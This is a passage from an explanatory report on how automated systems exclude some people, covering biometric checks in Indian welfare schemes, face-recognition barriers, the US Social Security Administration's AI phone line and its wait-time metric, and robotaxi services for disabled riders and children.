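Those people could still get paid, because the same agent gave cash to anyone without a card and recorded it by hand on a paper roster. Agents could also pay cardholders when the reader broke down or the fingerprint did not match. After two years, only about half of all payments were going to people with cards. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards had the same shorter waits as everyone else.

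| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
| Person has no card or linked number | Agent pays by hand against a roster | No effective manual route |
| Fingerprint does not match | Agent can still pay | Password sent by text message |
| Pace | About half of payments converted in two years | Machines in over 90% of shops within six months |
| Who gained from lower leakage | Workers and pensioners | The state |

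Few ration customers in Jharkhand could use the fallback password, because it required a phone they could count on having with them, with its number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record.

### How much of the difference was due to the override?

Muralidharan and colleagues think the main cause was political. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve things for beneficiaries, while Jharkhand, following national policy, wanted to save money. Andhra Pradesh's aim led to its generous manual override, but also to its slow rollout and its decision to let beneficiaries keep the gains. Neither state used a lottery to decide which places got an override, so the trials cannot isolate its effect.

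During the first stage in Jharkhand, shops received as much grain as before, so the new requirement caused the 10 per cent loss to households without a linked number. A dealer with a roster and permission to use it could have served them. In the second stage, many shops were short of grain, which this kind of override would not have fixed. The lack of an override therefore probably explains most of the early harm and much less of the later harm.

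A later survey from Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh is in one way a closer comparison, because it covers ration shops that used Aadhaar. Village revenue officers there could vouch for a customer when the technology failed. Two per cent of beneficiaries reported that they had lost rations because of a technical failure, and according to the survey, officials resolved these cases quickly. But Krishna is the richest district in the state, and the survey had no comparison group.

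### Face checks and facial difference

Banks, airports and government websites now use face checks in much the same way, but there is less evidence about whom these checks exclude. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes the difficulties they cause for acid attack survivors, people with craniofacial conditions and people healing from surgery. Often the camera will not accept the face at all, so the accuracy of the matching makes no difference. In 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to checks that require blinking.

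In a 2024 survey by the campaign group Face Equality International, 8 per cent of people with facial differences who had tried face unlock on a phone said it never worked for them. Among those who had tried passport e-gates, 58 per cent said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. These figures are not failure rates, because people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer and the gates sometimes fail travellers with typical faces too. But an answer of "never" suggests that the software cannot handle the person's face rather than that the person was unlucky.

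Some people told WIRED that failed face checks had kept them from using public services, and others said they had struggled to access financial services. *Failures in Face Recognition*, a Schneier on Security blog post, discusses those interviews. It attributes the failures to engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces, and calls for backup systems that are easy to access.

Vendors have made some changes. Apple lets iPhone owners turn off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open. The British company iProov uses coloured light to test for a living face, so users do not have to blink. Its product received an industry certificate in 2024 with a false rejection rate of 0.14 per cent in the laboratory, but Che points out that the certificate includes no separate result for people with facial differences. If the product always rejected the face of one user in a thousand,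 this would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average, so the overall rate could still be 0.14 per cent.

Agencies can also offer a route without a camera. Login.gov, a US government sign-in service used for online Social Security accounts, among other things, lets people prove their identity in person. Other fallbacks have the same fault as the check they replace. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* gives the example of instructions to centre an identity card in a photo, when a blind person cannot see whether it is centred. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems* reports research in which blind participants could use Apple's Face ID, which guides them by sound or vibration, but found the visual instructions of the identity company ID.me effectively inaccessible.

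### Strict checks, theft and an override that leaves a record

A shopkeeper who can serve customers without checking their fingerprints can also claim to have served customers who do not exist. Before smartcards were introduced in Andhra Pradesh, officials claimed wages in the names of real people who had done no work. After the cards were introduced, leakage fell only among households that had them. About 11 per cent of the households sampled from the employment scheme's lists were "ghosts" that did not exist or had moved away, and the cards made no clear difference to that share. Muralidharan and colleagues admit that they first saw the manual payments as a "design loophole". They came to think that the state had been prudent to tolerate some theft to avoid cutting off people entitled to the money.

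Theft hurts poor people too, since much of the stolen money was theirs. Fallbacks are also getting easier to abuse. The blind participants in Biometric Update's report described scams that use cloned voices, which make verifying people by phone riskier.

The state could check overrides without relying on the shopkeeper's word, though. It could require a record of each one, with the customer's name, the reason, the amount and the person who approved it, and then send inspectors to visit a random sample of those customers. This would turn an informal accommodation into a written rule. Someone other than the dealer could also vouch for the customer, as a village officer does in Krishna, since the dealer profits if grain goes missing.

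Such a system would also be cheaper to audit than it sounds, because the same people are falsely rejected again and again. After one home visit, an inspector could give a bricklayer with no readable fingerprints a standing exemption. The number of overrides is also roughly predictable. If 4 per cent of customers cannot pass, as in Rajasthan, a shop with 250 customers should need about ten a month. A dealer who faked all ten would be stealing 4 per cent of the grain, while leakage in Jharkhand was about 20 per cent with the fingerprint check in place.

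A fixed quota on overrides would be a mistake, however. A village of elderly labourers will need more overrides than average, and a dealer who fears punishment for exceeding a limit will start refusing people. Officials should visit a shop with a high count before they cut off its grain.

Nobody has tested this design against a strict check in a randomised trial. Recording payments on paper is not enough, since ghost beneficiaries stayed on the paper roster in Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend offline fallbacks, along with rapid surveys of beneficiaries to catch exclusion early. Complaints alone had misled officials in both states. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials whose income from theft was falling passed on so many stories of malfunction that the government nearly scrapped the cards. In Jharkhand, officials assumed that activists were exaggerating and did not take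 reports of people going without food seriously enough.

Even a complete log of overrides would cover only people who came to the shop and asked. Someone who has failed the check four times may stop coming, so inspectors would also have to visit households whose ration cards have gone unused.

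## The AI phone system at the US Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to about 74 million Americans, 11 million of whom receive disability payments, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. People call its national toll-free 800 number to apply, report a change or ask why a payment has not arrived. Claimants without an internet connection or a car may have no other way to reach the agency. Since August 2024, the SSA has rebuilt this line so that software answers first and handles more than a third of calls by itself.

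Indiana's welfare call centres failed within about two years, but Social Security's 800 number has become much faster. It is harder to tell whether the line still works for people the software cannot understand.

### How software came to answer the phone

In August 2024 the SSA moved its 800 number to a cloud-based phone platform. On the old platform, callers got busy signals once about 12,000 people were on the line, while some queues on the new one hold up to 40,000. The new platform offers to call people back if the estimated wait is longer than five minutes, and its chatbot answers 74 common questions. According to *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA's Office of the Inspector General, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

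The agency had previously worked on a chatbot but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team wanted to clean up the bot's policy data first so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. The Trump administration released it sooner. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later demand back. The bot gave him stock answers to questions he hadn't asked. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only when the bot malfunctioned.

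Meanwhile the agency was losing staff. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, uses federal personnel data to put the loss at about 7,500 people, or 13 per cent, between January 2025 and January 2026. The staff of the 800 number fell from about 4,700 at the start of fiscal 2025 to just over 4,000 by June. In July the agency began reassigning about 1,000 workers a day to the 800 number from field offices, the local branches where people can get help in person.

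The agency also pushed routine business onto its website. To open an account there, a claimant needs an email address and must pass an identity check that uses facial recognition, as Nextgov/FCW's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* explains. Claimants cannot always avoid this check by phoning. In March 2025 the SSA announced that people could no longer complete a benefit claim by phone, then reversed the decision within weeks. But it kept a similar rule for people changing the bank account that receives their payments. They needed either a code from the website or a visit to a field office, so a person whose face the software rejects would have to go to an office.

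### How the average speed of answer is computed

The SSA prefers to measure its phone service by the *average speed of answer*. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures and asked for an audit, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General published in December 2025. The auditors recalculated the agency's fiscal 2025 figures from the phone platform's data, found them accurate, and concluded that service had improved.

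The average speed of answer is the time that callers spend actively on hold, averaged over everyone who gets through to an employee. Callers who accept a callback the first time the platform offers one count as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. If *H* callers hold for an average of *h* minutes and *C* callers take a callback at once, then:

average speed of answer = (*H* × *h* + *C* × 0) / (*H* + *C*)

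Suppose that twelve people ring:

| What the caller does | Callers | Actual wait for each | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds until an employee answers | 3 | 60 minutes | 180 |
| Accepts a callback at once | 7 | 110 minutes | 0 |
| Gives up | 2 | 30 minutes, then nothing | Left out |

The average speed of answer is 180 divided by 10, or 18 minutes, although nobody spoke to an employee in under an hour. The ten people who got through waited 95 minutes on average. If one of the three people on hold had taken a callback instead, the average speed of answer would have dropped to 12 minutes, even though that caller would have waited 50 minutes longer.

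These invented numbers are close to the real ones. In fiscal 2025, 9.3 million callers held until an employee answered, and 23.8 million received a callback after an average of 109 minutes. Those who held waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. With these figures, the formula gives an average of about 17 minutes, compared with the auditors' figure of 15 for the year. Including callback waits would raise the average to about 95 minutes.

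Counting a callback as zero wait time is reasonable for measuring time spent on hold. Most people can get on with their day while they wait, but a claimant who has borrowed a phone may have to return it before the call comes. The system stops calling after three unanswered attempts, and the agency cancels any callbacks still outstanding at the end of the day.

The improvement during fiscal 2025 was real all the same:

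| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for those who held | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

The share of callers who stayed on hold rose from about 25 per cent in October to 37 per cent in September, a rough estimate made by dividing the first row by the second, so callers were not simply moving from the queue to callbacks. The extra staff probably helped a good deal, since the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when the field office workers arrived.

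The Social Security Administration's press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presented the audit as a vindication. Warren told Nextgov/FCW that the audit showed the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had lied about wait times. The agency's arithmetic was correct, but Bisignano had been using "wait time" and "average speed of answer" as if they meant the same thing. In the summer of 2025, the agency also stopped publishing callback wait times. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its published figures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

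About 25 million of the 94 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service because the caller hung up, missed the callback, never got one or heard a busy message. The average wait times exclude these calls. People who redialled are counted more than once, so fewer than 25 million people failed to get through, but nobody has published the exact number.

### Callers who never get the survey

Callers can take a short survey after speaking to an SSA employee. In fiscal 2025, 87 per cent of those who answered the relevant question said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated system never get this survey. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but people who rang because they cannot use a website are unlikely to do so.

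The survey leaves out callers handled by the bot, who account for all of the growth in the number of callers served. The claim that the agency helped many more people therefore depends on whether the bot helped them. The SSA served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 41 million in fiscal 2024. Automation handled roughly 3.6 million callers in 2024 and 35 million in 2025, so the number served by employees fell from about 37.5 million to 33 million. These are rough estimates, because the auditors did not check the 2024 figures, which came from a different phone platform.

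The agency counts a call as abandoned if the caller hangs up on the automated system without giving a response or completing a task, which 3.8 million callers did between May and September 2025. A caller who asks about overpayments, hears a stock answer about something else and hangs up may therefore be counted as served. Until April 2025, the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about two things counted twice, and the totals for those months may be too high.

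Staff review transcripts of callers' conversations with the bot, which should reveal answers that don't address the caller's question. The transcripts are less useful when the software has misheard the caller, because they contain the same mistake. A reviewer reading a few garbled words cannot easily tell whether the cause was a speech impairment, a bad connection or background noise.

### What benefits specialists encountered

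The best evidence about callers the bot fails comes from people who help them. *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) draws on interviews with 52 lawyers, paralegals and benefits specialists, held between July and September 2025. They worked at 32 organisations that together represent more than 8,000 people claiming disability benefits. Each interview lasted about 45 to 90 minutes, and the researchers asked whether each problem had existed before 2025.

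Many said that getting help from the SSA had always been hard and had become harder. A paralegal in the Kansas City region said her field offices used to have a "press one" menu, which was annoying but quick. Within the past month, an AI assistant had replaced it. Callers now had to state their business aloud, and the assistant often misunderstood them. She thought people with speech or hearing difficulties would not be able to get through it effectively. A benefits specialist in the Seattle region said a client with a speech disability came to her office for help because the bot could not understand him.

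Within a few weeks, many of the specialists had found that they could get past the bot by repeating a certain keyword until it put them through to a person. This works only for callers who know about it and can say the word clearly. If the Seattle client got past the bot, it was because he had a specialist to go to.

Callers who reached a person often still didn't get help. The new system could send a call for one field office to another, where staff could not see everything in the case file. One benefits specialist said it had become easy to reach a human, but "They just can't help you." The agency has since given staff wider access to files, though some specialists told the researchers that problems remained.

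Before 2025 many of them had also relied on an individual SSA employee. One lawyer could message "my person", who would find out why something was stuck and fix it. A specialist in the Denver region used to get answers to her emails within a day. Like Paulina's offer to Zacka at the antipoverty agency, these arrangements depended on someone inside who was willing to look at an odd case. As staff retired, left or moved to the phones, the emails went unanswered. The agency also cut its regional offices from ten to four, along with many of the officials who had dealt with cases that field offices could not resolve.

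The specialists described similar trouble with online accounts. Helping a client set up an account and an email address could take more than an hour. One lawyer spent 40 minutes trying to help an older man photograph his driving licence before they gave up. Some identity questions were about past addresses, which are hard to recall for someone who has moved between many temporary homes or has memory problems.

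They found some changes helpful:

- **Callbacks and estimated waits.** A lawyer in the Atlanta region no longer had to sit on hold without knowing whether anyone would answer.
- **Online case files.** Representatives could see more of a claimant's file and some decisions without ringing the agency.
- **A direct line to the payment centres.** The agency set this up in the autumn of 2025, after advocates asked for it, and early reports were good.

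The case files and the direct line are for professionals, so they help a claimant only through a representative. Savin and colleagues note that only a small percentage of disability claimants have one.

Interviews with advocates cannot show how common these problems are. Callers who get an answer from the bot do not need an advocate, so advocates mostly see people for whom something has gone wrong. The researchers recruited most of the advocates through national email lists, where those with complaints may have been quicker to volunteer. Eleven of the 32 interviews were in the Chicago region, compared with one each in the Boston, Dallas and Kansas City regions. Two disability rights organisations published the study, though the researchers say neither influenced its contents. The AI menu was very new at some offices, and the agency may have improved it since.

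The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it included nobody who was claiming without help, and Savin and colleagues think such people probably had a worse time. The study is good evidence that the AI menu stopped some disabled callers from reaching the agency, but it does not show how often this happened.

### The agency's reply and its figures for 2026

In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, an SSA spokesperson called the study "biased" and pointed to faster decisions and a backlog of initial disability claims more than 30 per cent smaller than in June 2024. The spokesperson also said that the agency regularly acts on feedback from advocates and beneficiaries. The backlog has little to do with whether a man with a speech disability can get past the phone menu, though it is a fair measure of the agency's performance.

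Bisignano told the Associated Press in June 2026 that people could use the phone system, talk to a person, or visit a field office with or without an appointment (ABC News, *After long waits at the Social Security Administration*, 2026). If that works in practice, a caller who cannot use the bot has a fallback. Critics replied that temporary staff transfers and a shift to online services had moved the bottlenecks around.

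The agency had its best results yet in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes, and the agency reported no busy signals in the last six months of the year. Automation handled 40 per cent of calls. Online accounts passed 105 million, and field offices served nearly 30 million visitors, whose average wait was more than 30 per cent shorter than in fiscal 2024.

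The size of the improvement in phone waits depends on which announcement one reads. The Social Security Administration (2026) used one starting point in May, the Social Security Administration (2026) used another in August, and the October results used a third:

| Announcement | New average speed of answer | Figure given for fiscal 2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 6.6 minutes | 42 minutes | 84% |
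| August 2026 | 0.6 minutes, in July alone | 34 minutes | 98% |
| October 2026 | 5.6 minutes, for the whole year | 28 minutes | Almost 80% |

The 42-minute figure is from November 2023, the worst month of fiscal 2024. The average for that year was 28 minutes, and the 34-minute figure may be an average for part of it. Only the October comparison is clearly between two full years, and it still shows a large improvement.

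The July figure of 0.6 minutes is difficult to interpret. Employees may have answered nearly everybody at once, in which case few callers would have needed a callback and the average wait would really have been about 0.6 minutes. But the formula would also give 0.6 minutes if one caller in a hundred held for an hour and the other 99 took callbacks. The first explanation is probably closer to the truth, because all the waits had fallen so far by September 2025. The callback figures would settle the question, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that the agency no longer publishes them regularly.

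The agency has added in-person help in some places. It sent mobile teams to remote parts of Alaska, where people often travel long distances to reach a field office, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026). While a team is in the area, people who can use neither the phone nor the website have another way to get help.

Even the smaller claims backlog may not be entirely good news, since a backlog can shrink because fewer people apply as well as because staff work faster. Savin and colleagues cite an Urban Institute analysis which found that disability applications fell by 7 per cent in fiscal 2025 and that the approval rate also dropped.

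### What happened when field offices closed

The SSA closed 118 field offices between 2000 and 2014. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) used these closures to measure how losing nearby help with applications affects whether disabled people apply. Field office staff help people fill in the forms, but state agencies make the medical decisions, so closing an office should not change who qualifies.

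The SSA was more likely to close offices with smaller local populations and other offices nearby, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they could observe predicted which of these offices would close first, and applications in the two groups had moved in parallel before the closures. They used the difference-in-differences method, as Wu and Meyer did in Indiana. The comparison covered 1,110 postcode areas, from three years before each closure to two years after.

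Applications fell by 10 per cent, and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent. Both effects lasted for at least the two years studied. The success rate of applications therefore fell by about 7 per cent, since 0.84 divided by 0.90 is 0.93. It should have risen if the extra trouble had mainly put off people who did not qualify.

Deshpande and Li also divided applicants by how severe their disability was, using the agency's own decisions:

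| Severity | How the agency decided | Fall in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Never approved | 5% (could be chance) |
| Medium | Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| High | Approved at first, might improve | 17% |
| Very high | Approved at first, not expected to improve | 3% (could be chance) |

The people most likely to disappear were those who qualified but whose cases were not obvious. They would have had to put together a convincing application and then appeal, and help matters most at those steps. Applications fell by 14 per cent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 per cent among college graduates. Some of the loss may instead be people who still applied but filled in the forms badly without help. The agency would have refused some who deserved approval, and they would look like low-severity cases in this table.

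Online filings rose by 14 per cent after a closure, but from a small base. The increase was not nearly enough to offset the 19 per cent fall in filings made in person or by phone.

Deshpande and Li attribute 54 per cent of the fall in applications to crowding at the neighbouring offices, 4 per cent to the longer drive and the rest to other costs of switching offices. This breakdown requires more assumptions than their main result, but applications also fell by about 5 per cent in areas around the neighbouring offices, where people had no further to travel because their own office was still open.

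Bisignano told the Associated Press that no field offices had closed. But field office workers do not serve visitors on days when they answer the 800 number, so an office can stay open and still become more crowded. If crowding deters people, his statement is less reassuring. The SSA Office of the Inspector General did not examine how this phone work affected field offices, although managers said they had seen no major problems. The shorter waits for visitors in fiscal 2026 support the managers' account. However, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that the agency stopped its regular updates on appointment waits in the summer of 2025. Bisignano released figures once, under pressure from Congress. They showed that most retirees and survivors who wanted to apply that August had to wait more than a month for an appointment.

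The 16 per cent is also a poor forecast because the closures differ from the recent changes. Throughout the study period, people could not apply online for Supplemental Security Income, and the phone line had no chatbot. The chatbot might reduce crowding by answering simple questions, which would leave employees more time for difficult cases.

### The missing figures on disabled callers

No published figure shows how disabled callers fare on the 800 number. The auditors sorted fiscal 2025 calls by how they ended but gave no separate results for people with speech, hearing or cognitive disabilities. The agency's announcements for fiscal 2026 don't give them either. Warren told KFF Health News that the bot made it nearly impossible to get help for someone who needs a sign language interpreter, but she gave no numbers.

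The agency has not published how often the software fails to understand a caller, how many of those callers later reach an employee, or how many never call again. Some of this would be hard to measure even if the agency tried. If a caller hangs up before the software understands anything, the agency may have a record of the phone number and the length of the call, but not of the caller's name, question or disability.

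## Robotaxis and the passengers a driver used to help

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no employee in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator in the United States. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it was providing more than a million rides a month by January 2026, and in October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Removing the driver takes away someone who could help an unusual passenger or refuse to take one.

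### What a driver does besides driving

Waymo described its substitutes for a driver's help in a safety plan sent to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, in January 2026. The Service Employees International Union's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) reproduces the plan as part of the union's case against Waymo over children riding alone.

| What a driver may do | What Waymo offers instead | What it cannot do |
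|---|---|---|
| Find the passenger | The rider can make the car chime or honk, or follow walking directions with vibrating cues. Remote staff can look through the car's cameras and guide the rider. | Get out and offer an arm |
| Stop close to the door | A setting that keeps walks short, and a button that moves the car further along the kerb | Notice that a rider who has not used them walks with difficulty |
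| Fold and stow a wheelchair | A van with a human driver, from a partner company | Lift the chair into a driverless car |
| Notice that a passenger is ill | Interior cameras, a help button, and remote staff who call 911 | Give first aid |
| Wake a sleeping passenger | Remote staff talk through the speakers, then call 911 | Shake the passenger's shoulder |
| See that a rider is a child | The account holder confirms that she is at least 18 | Reliably tell the age of whoever gets in |

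Some of these substitutes are better than what they replace. A Shucle passenger relied on the driver for a more convenient stop, while Waymo's setting for short walks works the same way for everyone who turns it on, even when the car has to take a longer route. But the rider needs a smartphone and has to know the setting exists, whereas a driver may see a white cane and pull up closer without being asked.

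Remote staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. Los Angeles's transport department proposed defining a reasonable wait as no more than three minutes, but Waymo opposed any fixed standard, arguing that staffing and response times may vary as it grows.

A remote team serves many cars, so one event can overload it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross a junction where the lights are out, and by about 5 pm there were so many requests that some cars sat waiting in the road. Waymo suspended its service an hour later. The separate team that helps riders is also shared between cars. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point that day, each of which would have had its own driver if it had been an ordinary taxi.

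### Riders with guide dogs

Blind riders have gained the most from having no driver, because many human drivers refuse to carry guide dogs. In September 2025 the US government sued Uber for discriminating against disabled passengers. The government is seeking $125 million for people who had complained, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Uber for Denying Rides to Passengers with Service Dogs*.

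The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Uber receives thousands of complaints of disability discrimination a year, and it names 17 people whom Uber or its drivers mistreated. Julie Tamez, a blind woman in Texas, was getting into a car with her guide dog in 2022 when the driver swore at her and drove off with both of them still partly inside. From May 2023 to April 2025 she had no guide dog, and no driver refused her after arriving. In the five months after she got a new dog, at least 12 drivers did. The dog is by far the most likely explanation, since the rider was the same person throughout.

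Other riders were afraid of the drivers who did take them. Valerie Hyatt, who is legally deafblind, had to suggest calling the police before a driver would carry her and her dog. He then took an indirect route, pulled into a car park that was not on the way, and played music so loudly that it hurt her ears.

Some refusals are also never recorded as refusals. One driver told a passenger that he regularly avoided service animals by claiming the rider had not been at the pickup point. Uber's records would then show a missing passenger, as Indiana's records showed claimants who had "failed to cooperate".

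Two organisations that train guide dogs have surveyed ride-hailing users about refusals. About 80 per cent of those who answered The Seeing Eye's survey had been refused at some point because of their dog. Pet Age's *Guide Dogs for the Blind Rideshare Survey Results Reveal Most Respondents Denied* (2024) reports a figure of more than 83 per cent among 185 respondents to the other survey, by Guide Dogs for the Blind. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and anyone who takes enough rides is likely to be refused eventually. A more useful result from The Seeing Eye is that about 40 per cent of respondents were refused at least a quarter of the time.

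Rules for drivers have not stopped them from refusing service animals. In 2016 Uber settled an earlier case by agreeing to dismiss drivers who knowingly did so. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) recounts that four years later a court found that Uber was substantially complying and that refusals had fallen, "albeit only slightly". Uber has since let riders tell the driver about a service animal in advance. This can save a rider from waiting for a driver who will refuse, but it also makes refusing easier. Hyatt once told two drivers about her dog before they arrived, and both cancelled.

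In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Uber's request to dismiss the government's suit. The court's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) does not decide whether Uber discriminates, which the government still has to prove.

Waymo riders do not have to announce a service animal or show paperwork, and they can take extra time to settle the animal before the car leaves. *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, quotes Claire Stanley, a guide dog user who works for the American Council of the Blind: "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no". She also worries about riding with a man she cannot see. Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder, sometimes travels an hour across San Francisco Bay just to ride in a Waymo. On one trip he had trouble finding the car, so he made it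 play a melody and walked towards the sound.

A Waymo costs about 30 per cent more on average than other ride-hailing services. Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and partially paralysed, would use only Waymo if it were cheaper, but she says the price is almost three times as high.

Waymo has given money to some of the disability organisations that advise it and has used blind riders' experiences in publicity campaigns. Stanley's employer advises Waymo. These ties are a reason for caution about how enthusiastic blind people are in general, but the evidence of refusals comes mainly from the government and from riders' complaints against a competitor. Uber has also paid for goodwill, sponsoring an American Council of the Blind conference in March 2025. According to the government's complaint, an Uber driver refused to take an attendee and her guide dog back to her hotel.

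### Wheelchair users

People who use folding wheelchairs can often move onto an ordinary car seat but may need somebody to put the chair in the boot. Drivers sometimes refuse to do this. In 2020 the ride-hailing company Lyft settled a federal case over such refusals, and it now requires drivers to help unless they are physically unable to. Such a rule can't work in a driverless car. Passengers who travel with a companion or can lift the chair themselves can still use one, but others need a human-driven vehicle.

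People who have to stay in their wheelchairs cannot use Waymo's driverless cars at all. Its new electric van, the Ojai, became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*), but it has not solved the problem. That summer, a Waymo spokesman testified in Washington, D.C. that the company had not found a fully wheelchair-accessible electric vehicle that suited its technology. Part of the difficulty is that the bulky batteries in the floor of electric vehicles interfere with a ramp, according to Streetsblog, a transport news site. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, designed its own vehicle from scratch, but it cannot take a wheelchair either. Tesla says it is developing a vehicle that can.

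Waymo's fallback is a wheelchair-accessible van with a human driver, who helps the passenger in and out and secures the chair. How a rider gets one depends on the city, according to the help page Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*:

- In San Francisco and Los Angeles, she turns on a setting and books through the app.
- In Phoenix, she phones Waymo's support staff, who order the vehicle.
- In Las Vegas, she phones one of three local taxi companies herself.

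The Las Vegas arrangement adds little for wheelchair users, who could presumably call a taxi company before Waymo arrived. Riders whose speech is hard to understand over the phone are worse off there than in San Francisco, where they can book on a screen.

#### The dispute in Nevada

In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 driverless vehicles in the Las Vegas area. State law requires driverless car companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request. Most companies meet such demands by contracting with human-driven services, but Waymo did not yet have a contract in Nevada. Kelsey Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, filed an emergency petition on 26 August to halt the rollout.

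Waymo told Streetsblog that it would comply with the state's accessibility requirements. The regulator replied that it did not have to respond to a petition after making a decision. But Streetsblog points out that Nevada law allows 15 days to ask for a reversal, and that Brickl filed within that time.

Waymo's help page lists taxi companies that wheelchair users can call, which addresses only part of her complaint. Her wider objection is that the law should not let companies send disabled people to a separate service at all. She says such rides can cost more and involve longer waits.

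#### The debate in Washington

Washington's council has been considering a bill to allow fleets of up to 200 driverless vehicles, none of which would have to be wheelchair-accessible. NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* describes how this has divided disabled residents. One resident, Stanley, supports driverless cars because of the freedom they give her. Kelly Mack, a wheelchair user who says most of the accessible Ubers and Lyfts she orders cancel on her, asked the council to make wheelchair access a condition. Otherwise, she said, wheelchair users would have to sue for it.

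Jonathan Rogers, who heads the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, agrees with Mack. He thinks the city made a mistake when it let Uber and Lyft in over a decade ago without requiring them to provide accessible rides. The city requires taxi companies to make 20 per cent of their fleets accessible. In 2025 taxis completed more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides, about 96 per cent of the city's total, while all other companies together provided about 7,000.

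The taxi rule is probably not the only reason for this gap, but judging by the figures, a city cannot count on companies to provide accessible rides voluntarily. Waymo argues that it does not manufacture cars and cannot supply a vehicle that nobody makes. Rogers replied that taxi companies don't make cars either, don't own most of their fleets, and are far smaller. Both arguments have merit. A rule that every driverless car must take a wheelchair would probably keep Waymo out of Washington for now, which would hurt guide dog users. A rule that the company must provide enough accessible rides, with human drivers if necessary, would avoid this. Waymo told NOTUS it was assessing how to run such a fleet in Washington.

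Federal law gives wheelchair users less help than guide dog users. It forbids drivers to turn away service animals, but it does not require any company to buy accessible vehicles. The Congressional Research Service found three trials over accessible vehicles on Uber and Lyft, and the companies won all three.

### Passengers who fall asleep

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Austin officials say San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025. These numbers are small for a company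 that gives tens of thousands of rides a day in California alone.

A taxi driver can check on a sleeping passenger within seconds by shouting at him or shaking him. A robotaxi's remote assistant sees him only through a camera and may not be able to tell whether he is breathing. If the assistant can't tell, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of the calls, or roughly three of Austin's 99, end with a trip to hospital. In the other cases, ambulance or fire crews make the check a driver used to make, at public expense and while other people may need them.

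Calling 911 sooner would produce more of these false alarms, but waiting is dangerous for the few passengers who are ill. Kasendar was unharmed, and he says the response made him more likely to use Waymo. If he had collapsed, the same steps would have left him without treatment for most of an hour.

Waymo's product manager, David Margines, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know what to do. This is plausible when the system detects a problem. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to hospital in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant checked on her and called 911. A passenger who lies still is harder to interpret, because sleep, drunkenness and unconsciousness can look alike on camera. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures on emergencies during rides, so outsiders can't compare how quickly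 they respond to different kinds of emergency.

### Children travelling alone

California does not allow anyone under 18 to ride in a driverless car without an adult, but many minors do. Veronica Rivera, a social worker in Los Angeles, uses Waymo to get her 13-year-old daughter home from school. She first tried Uber and Lyft, but drivers tended to cancel when they found out that the passenger was a child. The New York Times reported her story in January 2026, and the Service Employees International Union included the article in its exhibits.

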